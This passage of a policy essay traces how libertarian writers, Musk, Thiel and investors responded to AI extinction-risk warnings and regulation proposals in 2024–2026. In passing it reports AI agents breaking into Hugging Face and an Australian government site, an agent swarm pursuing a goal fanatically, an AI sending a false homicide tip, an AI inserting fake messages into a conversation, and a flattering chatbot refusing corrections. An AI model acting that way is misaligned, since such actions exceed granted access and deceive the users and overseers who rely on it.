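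But somebody has to decide how likely the harm is, and an official who can charge a company for harm it hasn't done could use that power against almost any business. A libertarian who trusts courts to deal with proven harm has good reason to dislike the idea. No existing institution could collect the money worldwide, either. That is partly why people who like the idea in theory still turn to states, which at least have some experience negotiating arms treaties.

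Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) made the free-market case on LessWrong in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, arguing that governments have poor incentives and will probably regulate AI badly. One critic, who mentioned his own libertarian past, answered that this doesn't make it harmful to campaign for a specific, well-designed rule. Tabarrok replied that American environmentalists had won the legal powers they wanted in the National Environmental Policy Act, but others then used those powers for different ends. Another LessWrong contributor took a similar view in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a collection of very short stories about rules that backfire. The contributor expected more than one of the stories to come true if heavy regulation passed.

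These objections should trouble Yudkowsky, who in 2011 expected nine in ten interventions to go wrong. But if he is nearly certain that everyone will die otherwise, a policy with a one-in-ten chance of working is still worth trying. The disagreement is mostly about how likely extinction is if governments do nothing, and someone who puts it at 1% can accept the rest of his reasoning and still reject the treaty.

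### Why libertarian supporters are unusually frightened

Libertarians who support AI rules tend to be more pessimistic about AI than other supporters. This pattern could appear even if people's politics had no bearing on how much they fear AI, through a selection effect that statisticians call Berkson's bias. People come to support AI rules through a combination of fear of AI and tolerance of regulation, so supporters with little tolerance of regulation, such as libertarians, must have a strong fear of AI.

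Three hypothetical people each support a rule only if they think the chance of AI killing everyone is above some threshold. The libertarians among them have a higher threshold because they dislike rules more.

| Person | Politics | Estimated chance of extinction | Supports a rule only above | Supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Not libertarian | 30% | 10% | Yes |
| Ben | Libertarian | 50% | 40% | Yes |
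| Carl | Libertarian | 10% | 40% | No |

Among the supporters, the libertarian gives a 50% chance of extinction and the non-libertarian gives 30%. But the two libertarians together average 30%, the same as Anna. Someone who met only the supporters would overestimate how worried libertarians are, because they would never hear from Carl.

If you know their politics, you can infer that Ben puts the chance above 40%, but only that Anna puts it above 10%. Ben's support is therefore better evidence of what he believes than Anna's is of what she believes. It is no evidence of what Carl believes, and campaigners who present Ben as proof that libertarians are starting to support regulation are misleading people.

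Ben's sincerity does not make him right, either. The earlier example with Bayes' rule assumed that a libertarian can tell whether AI is dangerous. If Ben and nine friends who agree with him all got their fear from Yudkowsky's essays, their ten endorsements provide little more evidence than one would, and the reader would do better to judge the essays.

A comment by Seth Finkelstein under Aaronson's post about SB 1047 is evidence against the more cynical explanation that professed libertarians ask for regulation all the time. Finkelstein had grown used to hearing rationalists complain, on almost every question of technology policy, that rules strangle innovation. He was amazed that so many prominent technology people now found regulation reasonable and, if he remembered correctly, they had not been asking for it all along. He doubted that they would support rules against racist or sexist algorithms.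 He also thought the bill's large majorities in the legislature were a sign of big money behind it, and called the bill pure regulatory capture.

Finkelstein was right about the selectiveness, but it follows from the argument from delay, since someone who accepts only rules that might prevent mass death will reject most others. His suspicion about money is weaker, given how many of the richest companies opposed the bill. There is more reason to be cynical about AI companies, which can sound more reasonable by supporting regulation in general while opposing every actual bill. OpenAI's record looks rather like this, since it asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Yudkowsky has no AI company, and his treaty would leave the whole industry worse off.

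### Peter Thiel, an early funder who became a critic

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, seems to have moved in the opposite direction. He explained his own libertarianism in Cato Unbound in 2009, two years before Yudkowsky did, and was an early funder of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation as a past supporter that gave $1,627,000.

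By Thiel's account, Yudkowsky's side changed more than he did, so he doesn't seem to have funded a campaign against AI and then changed his mind. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) has a transcript of a talk at the Oxford Union in which Thiel recalled that Yudkowsky's institute had originally wanted to speed technology up, with a little care. By 2015 he felt that its people were no longer pushing as hard, and had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits. Thiel said that Yudkowsky's April 2022 post about helping humanity "die with slightly more dignity" had finally confirmed his suspicion.

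In September 2025 Thiel began a lecture series in San Francisco about the Antichrist. According to SpaceDaily, he said that in this century the Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]". Thiel fears that a leader will promise peace and safety and use that promise to build a stagnant world government, and he regards AI as the one promising way out of stagnation. He saw signs of such a government in financial regulation, and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money".

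In a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several Christian denominations said Thiel's view was incompatible with conventional Christian belief. That was a fair answer to the theology, but Thiel also had a political point. Yudkowsky's treaty would need an international body with control over the world's most powerful chips, and others besides Thiel would fear it. But Thiel exaggerated when he accused Yudkowsky of wanting to stop all science, and his fear of world government has no bearing on whether AI would kill everyone.

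Thiel has since published the argument. A critic in Fortune (2026) observed that Thiel's Antichrist, a mild administrator who talks about safety and global coordination, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Free-market writers usually make this accusation of self-interest against supporters of AI rules. Thiel may know something about the cause that outsiders don't, since he donated to it before turning against it. But as a libertarian investor, he would probably oppose a worldwide ban whether or not AI was dangerous, so his opposition is weak evidence that the danger is small.

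### What reached free-market readers

Ball had been reading the community's arguments since at least 2024. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he answered Mowshowitz's defence of SB 1047 in detail. Their disagreement was over the bill's text, including which models it would cover, and did not depend on whether either man was a libertarian. Ball also objected that Mowshowitz had made him sound hostile to all AI regulation, when he had already argued for reporting requirements on frontier models and mandatory safety standards in particular industries.

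Yudkowsky reached many more people, mostly through the harshest part of his proposal. He wrote in Time that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He complains that opponents shortened this to a call for bombing data centres, which sounds like an invitation to terrorists. He had one day to write the article, and he thought he had made it clear that he meant governments enforcing a treaty. But a libertarian who understood this might not have been much reassured, because governments would still be using force.

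Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares repeated the proposal in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their plan would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight and make AI research a crime. The technology policy analyst Neil Chilson called this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" in his review for Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, and devoted most of the review to the argument about AI itself.

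Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it. Chilson objected that these are different abilities, since Google Maps can predict traffic but can't drive a car. A language model only predicts, he argued, and engineers write the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans. This is a good objection to any attempt to prove the danger by definition, but it is much weaker as a description of AI in 2026, because the language models in today's agents do a great deal of the planning themselves. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company writing a plan for them to do so.

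Chilson's other main argument came from free-market economics. Markets predict shortages and direct resources, and they have made people rich even though nobody fully understands or controls them. He expected markets and societies to restrain a superintelligent AI, because it would have to deal with other complex systems whose behaviour it couldn't fully predict. But markets serve human wants because people do the buying and selling, and a superintelligent AI might not need human customers. It also wouldn't have to predict everything to defeat people, who can't predict everything either.

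Chilson told his readers about MIRI, LessWrong and effective altruism, but he didn't mention that Yudkowsky called himself a libertarian or that Cato had published his reasons. Readers who knew Yudkowsky only from the review would have assumed he opposed free markets, so they had no reason to be surprised that he asked for government action.

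## Elon Musk in 2026, from review by rival companies to a call for slower development

By 2026 Elon Musk had far more at stake in AI than when he endorsed SB 1047. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February and first sold shares to the public in June. Musk now ran a listed company that built frontier models and rented computing capacity to Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors.

During the year he described the danger in increasingly strong terms, but the measures he supported were milder than the law he had backed in 2024.

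| Date | What Musk did | What he endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | Wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047 | A law |
| 20 July 2026 | Proposed that rival companies review frontier models before release | A voluntary measure, with government as a last resort |
| 11 September 2026 | Roughly accepted a one in ten chance of human extinction | The risk |
| 12 September 2026 | Agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI | The risk and a voluntary measure, possibly also a law |
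| 14 September 2026 | Called the danger of AI "very significant" | The risk |
| 29 September 2026 | Signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A voluntary measure |

### Review by rival companies

The Economist interviewed Musk on Monday 20 July and published the interview that Thursday. Quiroz-Gutierrez described Musk's plan in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The leading AI companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and would give one another a week or two with each new model before its release. "Competitors can keep each other honest," Musk said. The government would act only if a company had flagged a problem and the developer wasn't working to fix it. Musk wanted the system to start immediately because he thought even six months was a long delay in AI.

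Musk's reason was that someone in government who lacks deep technical knowledge and isn't building frontier AI would struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release. President Trump had signed an order in June asking companies to voluntarily let the government oversee unreleased models, so Musk could have supported official review without supporting compulsion, but he preferred to rely on competitors. In the same month he praised a proposal on AI standards by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

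Musk's plan could appeal to libertarians because it needs no new agency, the reviewers would understand the technology, and it relies on competition, which free-market readers trust more than they trust officials. It would also go further than companies do now. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show one another unreleased models, and xAI is not a member.

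But competitors may not be reliable safety inspectors. In 2024 Musk compared AI to any other product that might endanger the public, and Boeing does not decide whether a SpaceX rocket is safe to launch. A company that finds a real danger in a rival's model may keep quiet because the rival will soon review one of its own. Suppose a warning costs the company that receives it $200 million in delayed sales, and a company that warns about a rival today becomes 50 percentage points more likely to receive a warning itself. Warning about the rival then costs the reviewer $100 million on average, while most of the benefit goes to the public. And since the government would act only when a developer ignored a warning, companies could keep it out by never warning about one another.

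A reviewer might also exaggerate a problem to delay a better product, or use the fortnight to learn how to copy it. Start-ups would have reason to worry too, because a handful of established developers who meet regularly and can delay a release look rather like the cartel that Andreessen warned about in 2023, even if no government created it.

Musk made his proposal in an interview he gave before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain it. After the disclosure, he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a summary of recent AI advances that included the attack. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses humans and technology changes too fast for anyone to predict or control.

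Even if the attack alarmed Musk, he was still determined to compete. On 25 August, Landymore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that Musk had given a reason why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. As the headline suggests, Landymore could not make sense of it.

### From "psy op" to "Dario is right"

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.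 The announcement had 172 million views by the time Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but far fewer people had noticed. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mostly to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also noted that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

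Musk first accused Coxon of taking part in a "psy op" (psychological operation) and wrote that the resignation seemed "like a setup", as Legum (2026) recounted in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*. It was odd for Musk to dismiss Coxon this way, because he had been warning about AI since at least 2017 and had already told the public what Coxon was telling it. The sudden reach of the post may have made Musk suspicious, but he gave no evidence that anyone had arranged it.

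Meanwhile, three of Coxon's colleagues backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

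By Friday 11 September, Musk had changed his tone. He took credit for having long warned about AI and, in Legum's words, "more or less" agreed that AI has roughly a one in ten chance of causing human extinction. That claim was much stronger than any in his 2024 post.

The next day, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed pacing, which means leaving more time between advances in frontier AI so that companies and outsiders can test each one. He gave two reasons for doing this now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which he thought could outrun people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him that a swarm of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically, even sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet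 with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
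3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought the pause that Musk and others had demanded in 2023 made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. By 2026 he considered the models of the day "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

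*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk replied on X within hours. Bates (2026) took the headline *'Dario is right'* from that reply. Altman also agreed and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access.

It is unclear how much of Amodei's essay Musk was endorsing. The essay covers the danger, voluntary commitments and some role for the state. Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, and warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Someone who says "Dario is right" may mean only that AI companies should slow down. Musk's reply also does not commit him to the mandatory testing and power to block releases that Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because that essay came out eleven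 weeks later.

On a podcast on Monday 14 September, Musk said that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". Campaigners had valued Musk as an unexpected messenger for the same reason. Less than a week earlier, he had called Coxon, a researcher who gave such a warning, part of a plot. Hubinger and his colleagues may have convinced him that Coxon was sincere. Musk may also have noticed that an enormous audience was frightened and that he could claim to have warned it first.

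### What SpaceX stood to gain

Musk's company competed with Anthropic, supplied it and answered to shareholders, which gave him reasons both to want a slowdown and to fear one.

SpaceX was behind in AI. In July Musk conceded that Anthropic led the field and that he had been "clearly wrong" about it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). He wrote that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best. A company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, as xAI would have gained from the six-month pause of 2023. It also gains from Musk's July plan, because it can learn more than the leader can from a week or two with rivals' unreleased models.

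SpaceX sold computing capacity to Anthropic, so it had reason to want Anthropic to keep growing. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's filings with the securities regulator showed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on that capacity. If a slowdown led Anthropic to buy a tenth less than that, SpaceX would lose about $12 billion in revenue. The loss could be smaller if the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay anyway, or if Anthropic uses the computers for safety tests instead of training.

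The effect on shareholders is less clear. Public fear of AI could lead to stricter laws and lower SpaceX's share price. But SpaceX had already gone public, so that fear could no longer disrupt its share sale. Its two main rivals were still preparing to go public, and on 11 September Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares that year because concern about safety made it a bad moment.

Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist whom Legum quoted, suggested instead that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking about cheap Chinese models and wanted the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety. That theory fits Musk badly, whether or not it is right about those companies. He had asked that the government act only as a last resort, and neither his July plan nor a voluntary slowdown among American companies would stop a Chinese company from releasing a cheap model. An American slowdown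 would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

### Conviction and self-interest as explanations

Musk probably believes that AI is dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argued that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. That holds for Musk and xAI, which he founded more than five years after comparing AI to North Korea. Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question covered more than extinction, but the answers suggest that Musk's estimate of one in ten is fairly ordinary among people who study AI.

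Conviction explains less well why Musk moved from supporting a state law to favoring review by rivals. If he thought AI dangerous enough for a law in 2024, he should have wanted at least as strong a law in 2026, when the models were far more capable. Instead, his July plan had neither the outside audits nor the penalties of SB 1047. In 2024 he owned a young company that might not have crossed the bill's thresholds for some time, while in 2026 he ran a listed company with its own frontier models. Self-interest would lead him to support binding rules less as they became more likely to apply to him.

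There are reasons not to overstate the change. SB 1047 did not require officials to approve models, so it was compatible with Musk's complaint that officials can't judge them. He also described regular meetings between companies as "the most immediate thing that we could do", which leaves room for a law later. Someone who thinks six months is too long to wait has a good reason to begin with steps that don't need legislation. Musk had also worked for Trump for part of 2025, cutting federal staff and spending, which may have lowered his opinion of officials further. But none of this explains why he wanted the government to stay out unless a company ignored a warning.

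A reader can put rough numbers on this. Suppose he begins by thinking it equally likely that conviction or self-interest mainly determines which measures Musk supports. He thinks that a Musk guided by conviction would have moved from a state law to industry review with probability 0.2, and a Musk guided by self-interest with probability 0.6. After seeing the move, he should give self-interest a probability of:

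(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks Musk's time in Washington really changed his mind would choose a figure higher than 0.2. At 0.4, for example, the result falls to 60%.

Musk's support for pacing is consistent with both explanations, since he would want the leading companies to slow down whether he feared extinction or his company was behind. His insistence in August that his company had to build powerful AI first is also consistent with both. Someone who fears AI may prefer that everyone slow down but still race if others are racing, because he trusts himself more than he trusts them. Someone who wanted to win would also have said what Musk said in August, and then what he said in September in the hope that his rivals would stop.

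Neither conviction nor competitive calculation explains Musk's "psy op" post well. If he was acting on conviction, he should have welcomed Coxon's warning, and as a competitor he should have enjoyed watching an Anthropic researcher accuse Anthropic of recklessness, although he might also have worried about upsetting a large customer. He may have posted before thinking, which is a reason not to assume that everything he wrote that week was strategic.

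xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota is easier to explain, but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Minnesota had passed a law restricting the use of AI to make nude images of people without their consent. Legum reported that in the week of the podcast xAI again asked a federal court to block it, after a lower court had refused. xAI was already facing numerous lawsuits over sexually explicit images of real people that its chatbot, Grok, had generated, so it had an obvious interest in the outcome.

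A libertarian can consistently support rules against AI catastrophe and oppose nearly all other AI regulation, as Dean Ball does, so this lawsuit doesn't prove that Musk's fear of AI is insincere. It does show that his company will go to court against a state AI law that affects its products, which is relevant when judging his support for a measure that no court would enforce.

Musk would give better evidence of conviction by supporting a binding rule that burdened SpaceX more than its rivals, or by promising to delay a Grok model for a stated time whatever other companies did. Either would mean giving something up, as Hendrycks did with his stake in Gray Swan.

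### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Musk and five other technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the voluntary pledge asks companies that build frontier models to set up internal controls and outside audits. On paper, the pledge is stricter than Musk's July proposal, because an outside auditor has no competing product to protect and doesn't have to fear that the company it criticises will soon review the auditor's own work.

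The signature is weak evidence of Musk's own views. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI joined too, and they disagree about so much that signing can't have required any particular view of extinction. Refusing would also have been awkward for the head of a major government contractor. On the day of the ceremony, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The following Sunday, Musk announced that SpaceX's AI unit, which had taken the name SpaceXAI only in July, would become SpaceXSI. The renaming suggests that he wanted to please the White House at least as much as he wanted auditors in his company.

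The Accord also suited a businessman who wanted to avoid legislation. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in October that Trump had no interest in new regulations and had endorsed a framework for the companies to regulate themselves, and potentially one another. It added that all of the companies were pressing ahead in the meantime. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, since market incentives had produced the race that Amodei complained about.

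The arrangement may not stay entirely voluntary. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional". Musk had wanted the government to step in only when a company ignored a warning from its rivals, but here it stepped in after Anthropic had reported the problem itself.

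## How libertarian outlets, technology investors and Republican voters responded in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Musk agreed with Amodei that AI companies should slow down. An enormous number of people were already paying attention, so this was the best chance for a famous tech-libertarian to move a free-market audience. Outside an experiment, the weeks that followed are the closest thing to a test of whether one can.

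This was a poor test of whose words change readers' minds, because Musk, Coxon, Amodei, Altman and several of Coxon's former colleagues all spoke at the same time. The campaigner Tyler Johnston (2026) adds in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the same idea in July. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that month, which gave people a reason to worry regardless of who was speaking. Two days after Musk's post, President Trump told his supporters there was nothing to fear.

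ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes Trump's posts of Monday 14 September, in which he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Campaigners were counting on people to ask why AI companies would support regulation. Someone who expects companies to resist it may conclude that these companies have seen something frightening, but Trump concluded there was a conspiracy. Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists suggests instead that they expected regulation to bankrupt their competitors rather than themselves.

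### What Reason and Cato published

Reason covered the warnings closely, publishing Robby Soave's *AI Doom Is Misguided, Not a Psyop* on 11 September and Matthew Petti's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* on 22 September. On 25 September, Steven Greenhut told its readers not to build a bunker yet. In October, *Sam Altman says 'some bad things' will happen with AI* (Ibrahim, 2026) defended Altman, and Tosin Akintola argued in Reason against a "federal power grab". In November, Petti defended models that anyone can download, again in Reason.

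| Article | Whom it names | Does the writer credit them? | Does the writer allege self-interest? | Reply to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soave, Reason, 11 September | Coxon and Evan Hubinger; Musk as their accuser | Rejects the charge of a plot | Partly | Asks where the 10% estimate comes from |
| Petti, Reason, 22 September | Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei | No | No, he blames ideology | Questions the assumptions about superintelligence |
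| Greenhut, Reason, 25 September | Yoshua Bengio | Partly, and admits to unease | Says rules would protect big companies | Doubts that regulators could control AI |
| Ibrahim, 6 October | Altman | Yes | No | Agrees that benefits can justify risks |
| Akintola, Reason, 9 October | AI executives as a group | For openness about the risks | No | Prefers lawsuits to new rules |
| Petti, Reason, 19 November | Amodei | No | Not directly | Defends open-weight models |

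Soave's article presents Musk as an opponent of the people giving the warning. It discussed Musk's claim that Coxon was part of a "psyop" and came out the day before Musk agreed with Amodei, so readers of Reason first encountered the best-known tech-libertarian in the affair as a sceptic. The magazine did report his change of position. The notes to a podcast it released on 14 September link to an article by Liz Wolfe on how other technology leaders had "cosigned" Amodei's call. But the later writers argued mostly with people from Anthropic, and Musk's support for a slowdown doesn't seem to have influenced them. He had taken both sides within a week, which gave careful readers little reason to follow him.

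Soave told supporters of AI to avoid paranoia and bad faith, and he noted that Hubinger had expressly denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. But he remained suspicious of Anthropic's motives. He wrote that the warnings could still be a stunt, since a product that might destroy the world sounds impressive. He also complained that the company was begging the government to constrain its competitors as well as itself, and compared this with Meta's support for social media laws that might cement its lead.

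Soave's best point was to ask how anyone had arrived at Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, and what specific threats it covered. He conceded that if the risk were that high, most people wouldn't want the companies to continue. He also asked whether the researchers had weighed the chance that superintelligence would save millions of lives. That chance matters to the decision, but it can't make extinction less likely. A 10% chance of killing about 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and saving millions of lives would not come close to offsetting that.

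Petti explained the warnings differently. He thought that AI researchers and the people who fear AI share "an almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity. He used the philosopher Émile Torres's label TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of related beliefs that includes effective altruism. This is kinder than calling Hubinger a salesman, but it is a similar reason to discount his warning, because a believer, like someone with shares to sell, would give the warning whether or not it was true. But people can also come to believe something because of the evidence, and Petti would have to show that these researchers didn't.

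He did go on to the evidence, asking whether AI would ever beat humans at all kinds of tasks, whether AI that builds better AI would improve out of control, and whether something very intelligent could stay fixed on a destructive goal. He also doubted that intelligence alone could overcome human will and economic forces. All of these premises are open to argument, but a catastrophe might not require every one to be true. The swarm of AI agents that Amodei feared, for example, would have to be very good at hacking computers but could be very bad at many other things.

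Petti's main political objection was that would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, wanted to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly", which would leave the public knowing less about AI and without the tools to defend itself. Vitalik Buterin has the same fear, although he thinks the danger from AI is real. Petti supported the charge with *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known people in AI safety. In the happier one, the American government puts every laboratory under presidential control and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Libertarians have good reason to dislike that outcome, but it is only a scenario. Amodei's September essay had asked for outside evaluators at several competing companies, so the charge fits Yudkowsky's treaty much better than it fits pacing.

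In November, Petti accused an alliance of China hawks and safety activists of trying to stop companies from running open-weight models on their own computers. He reported that Amodei denied having pushed for a ban on Chinese models, and quoted Amodei's concern that nobody can easily monitor open-weight models or withdraw them after release. Eleven days later, after two months of argument, the magazine was still critical of Amodei and called his plan for mandatory testing anticompetitive.

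Altman got a much warmer reception in October, after he said on a podcast that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and that this view set OpenAI apart from stricter advocates of safety. Ibrahim defended him, arguing that progress has always required people to accept some risk. Altman had as much money at stake then as in September, when he supported a slowdown. If his interest in OpenAI was a reason to doubt his warning, it was a stronger reason to doubt his reassurance, because a company benefits more obviously from being allowed to continue. Altman's September warning deserved to be judged on its merits, as Ibrahim judged his October remarks.

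On 29 September the Cato Institute published *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, in which Schlott (2026), who claims a fairly libertarian outlook, was suspicious "when everyone all of a sudden becomes very populist and passionate about an issue". Campaigners had hoped that agreement among such different people would be convincing. Schlott's suspicion is reasonable up to a point, because people who take up a cause in the same week may be copying one another. But the Hugging Face attack could also explain why so many people spoke up at once, and it would be a good reason to do so.

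### Pieces that moved towards concern

None of these pieces shows a libertarian writer clearly changing his mind, let alone because of a tech-libertarian.

Greenhut's column comes closest to agreeing about the danger itself. He wrote that he was "not liking" the odds Hubinger had given. He cited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that had documented 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI. In one, an AI inserted fake messages into a conversation so that the user seemed to have agreed to something. Greenhut also found his own conversations with a chatbot creepy. It flattered him about a dispute, turned harsh when he asked it to stop, and refused to correct a mistake about a book even after he said he was the author.

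Greenhut said these experiences helped him understand why people wanted laws on AI, but he still opposed them. He thought vague wording would produce lawsuits and paperwork, which large companies could afford more easily than start-ups. He also thought officials who struggle to improve the Department of Motor Vehicles' computers could never control systems that puzzle their own creators. That is a good objection to having officials redesign AI models, but a weaker one to a duty to report incidents, because officials can collect reports without understanding how a model works.

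To the extent that he changed his mind, it was because of a list of incidents and an annoying chatbot, neither of which needed a libertarian to vouch for it. Conservatives responded similarly in the dial tests that Engagious ran in the summer. They ignored Musk's name but took the risk more seriously when they heard about Hugging Face.

Akintola also took the incidents seriously while opposing new powers for the federal government. In September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers, and the Australian police were looking into an OpenAI agent that had got into a government website. Akintola found no sign that the companies had meant any harm, but wrote that this "doesn't excuse negligence". The article's headline was an appeal not to blame AI companies for what hackers do with their tools,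 which is compatible with blaming the companies for their own negligence. Dean Ball drew much the same line in 2025, when he proposed to protect companies from lawsuits over other people's misuse but not over their own models' escapes.

Liability was already the standard libertarian alternative to regulation, so Akintola's position had changed little. Ball's objection that a disaster could cost more than any company is worth still applied. Akintola discussed a report that AI executives privately expected a major event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that could cut off power and water.

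Londono was open to light-touch regulation in the November article for Cato, which is weak evidence of a change of mind. Some libertarian writers were thus more willing to discuss the danger by the end of the autumn and disagreed with the warnings more politely than Trump did, but they still opposed the rules.

### Founders, investors and the campaign on X

Public arguments among investors and technology commentators were much rougher. Johnston wanted to know who was behind the attacks on people who warn about AI. He used AI tools to help search X by keyword, collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, or argued that existing liability law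 makes new regulation unnecessary.

Johnston found that each line of attack long predated Coxon's resignation but became much more common just after it. Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including Andreessen Horowitz and the industry-affiliated advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that asked for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston concluded that the critics were running the kind of concerted campaign they accused their opponents of running.

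He is himself an advocate who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible conduct by AI companies. He acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism. He also reported evidence that industry ties do not fully explain the criticism. Several active critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as company hype.

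The larger problem is that he searched for attacks, so he would have ended up with a similar collection even if a thousand other investors had quietly changed their minds. A rise after 8 September is also unsurprising, since the whole country had started to discuss AI. People paid by the same industry may post the same thing because somebody told them to, or because they read the same news and agree, and the timing of their posts doesn't show which.

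His nine categories also mix dismissals, such as calling someone a cultist, with arguments, such as saying that the courts can deal with AI. That argument would be no better or worse if Andreessen Horowitz had paid for it. The study is good evidence that organised opponents responded to the warnings mostly by attacking the people who gave them, but it doesn't show what ordinary investors thought.

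An Associated Press reporter met some of these investors during Tech Week in San Francisco, and ABC News published her account as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). At a crowded event on Wednesday 7 October, founders and funders said the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies that build AI for defence and security. Speakers at one of Andreessen Horowitz's meetings that week praised the government's support for the industry. One speaker, from the market research firm PitchBook, began with the $1 trillion the government was allocating to defence, of which $13.5 billion would go to autonomous systems and AI.

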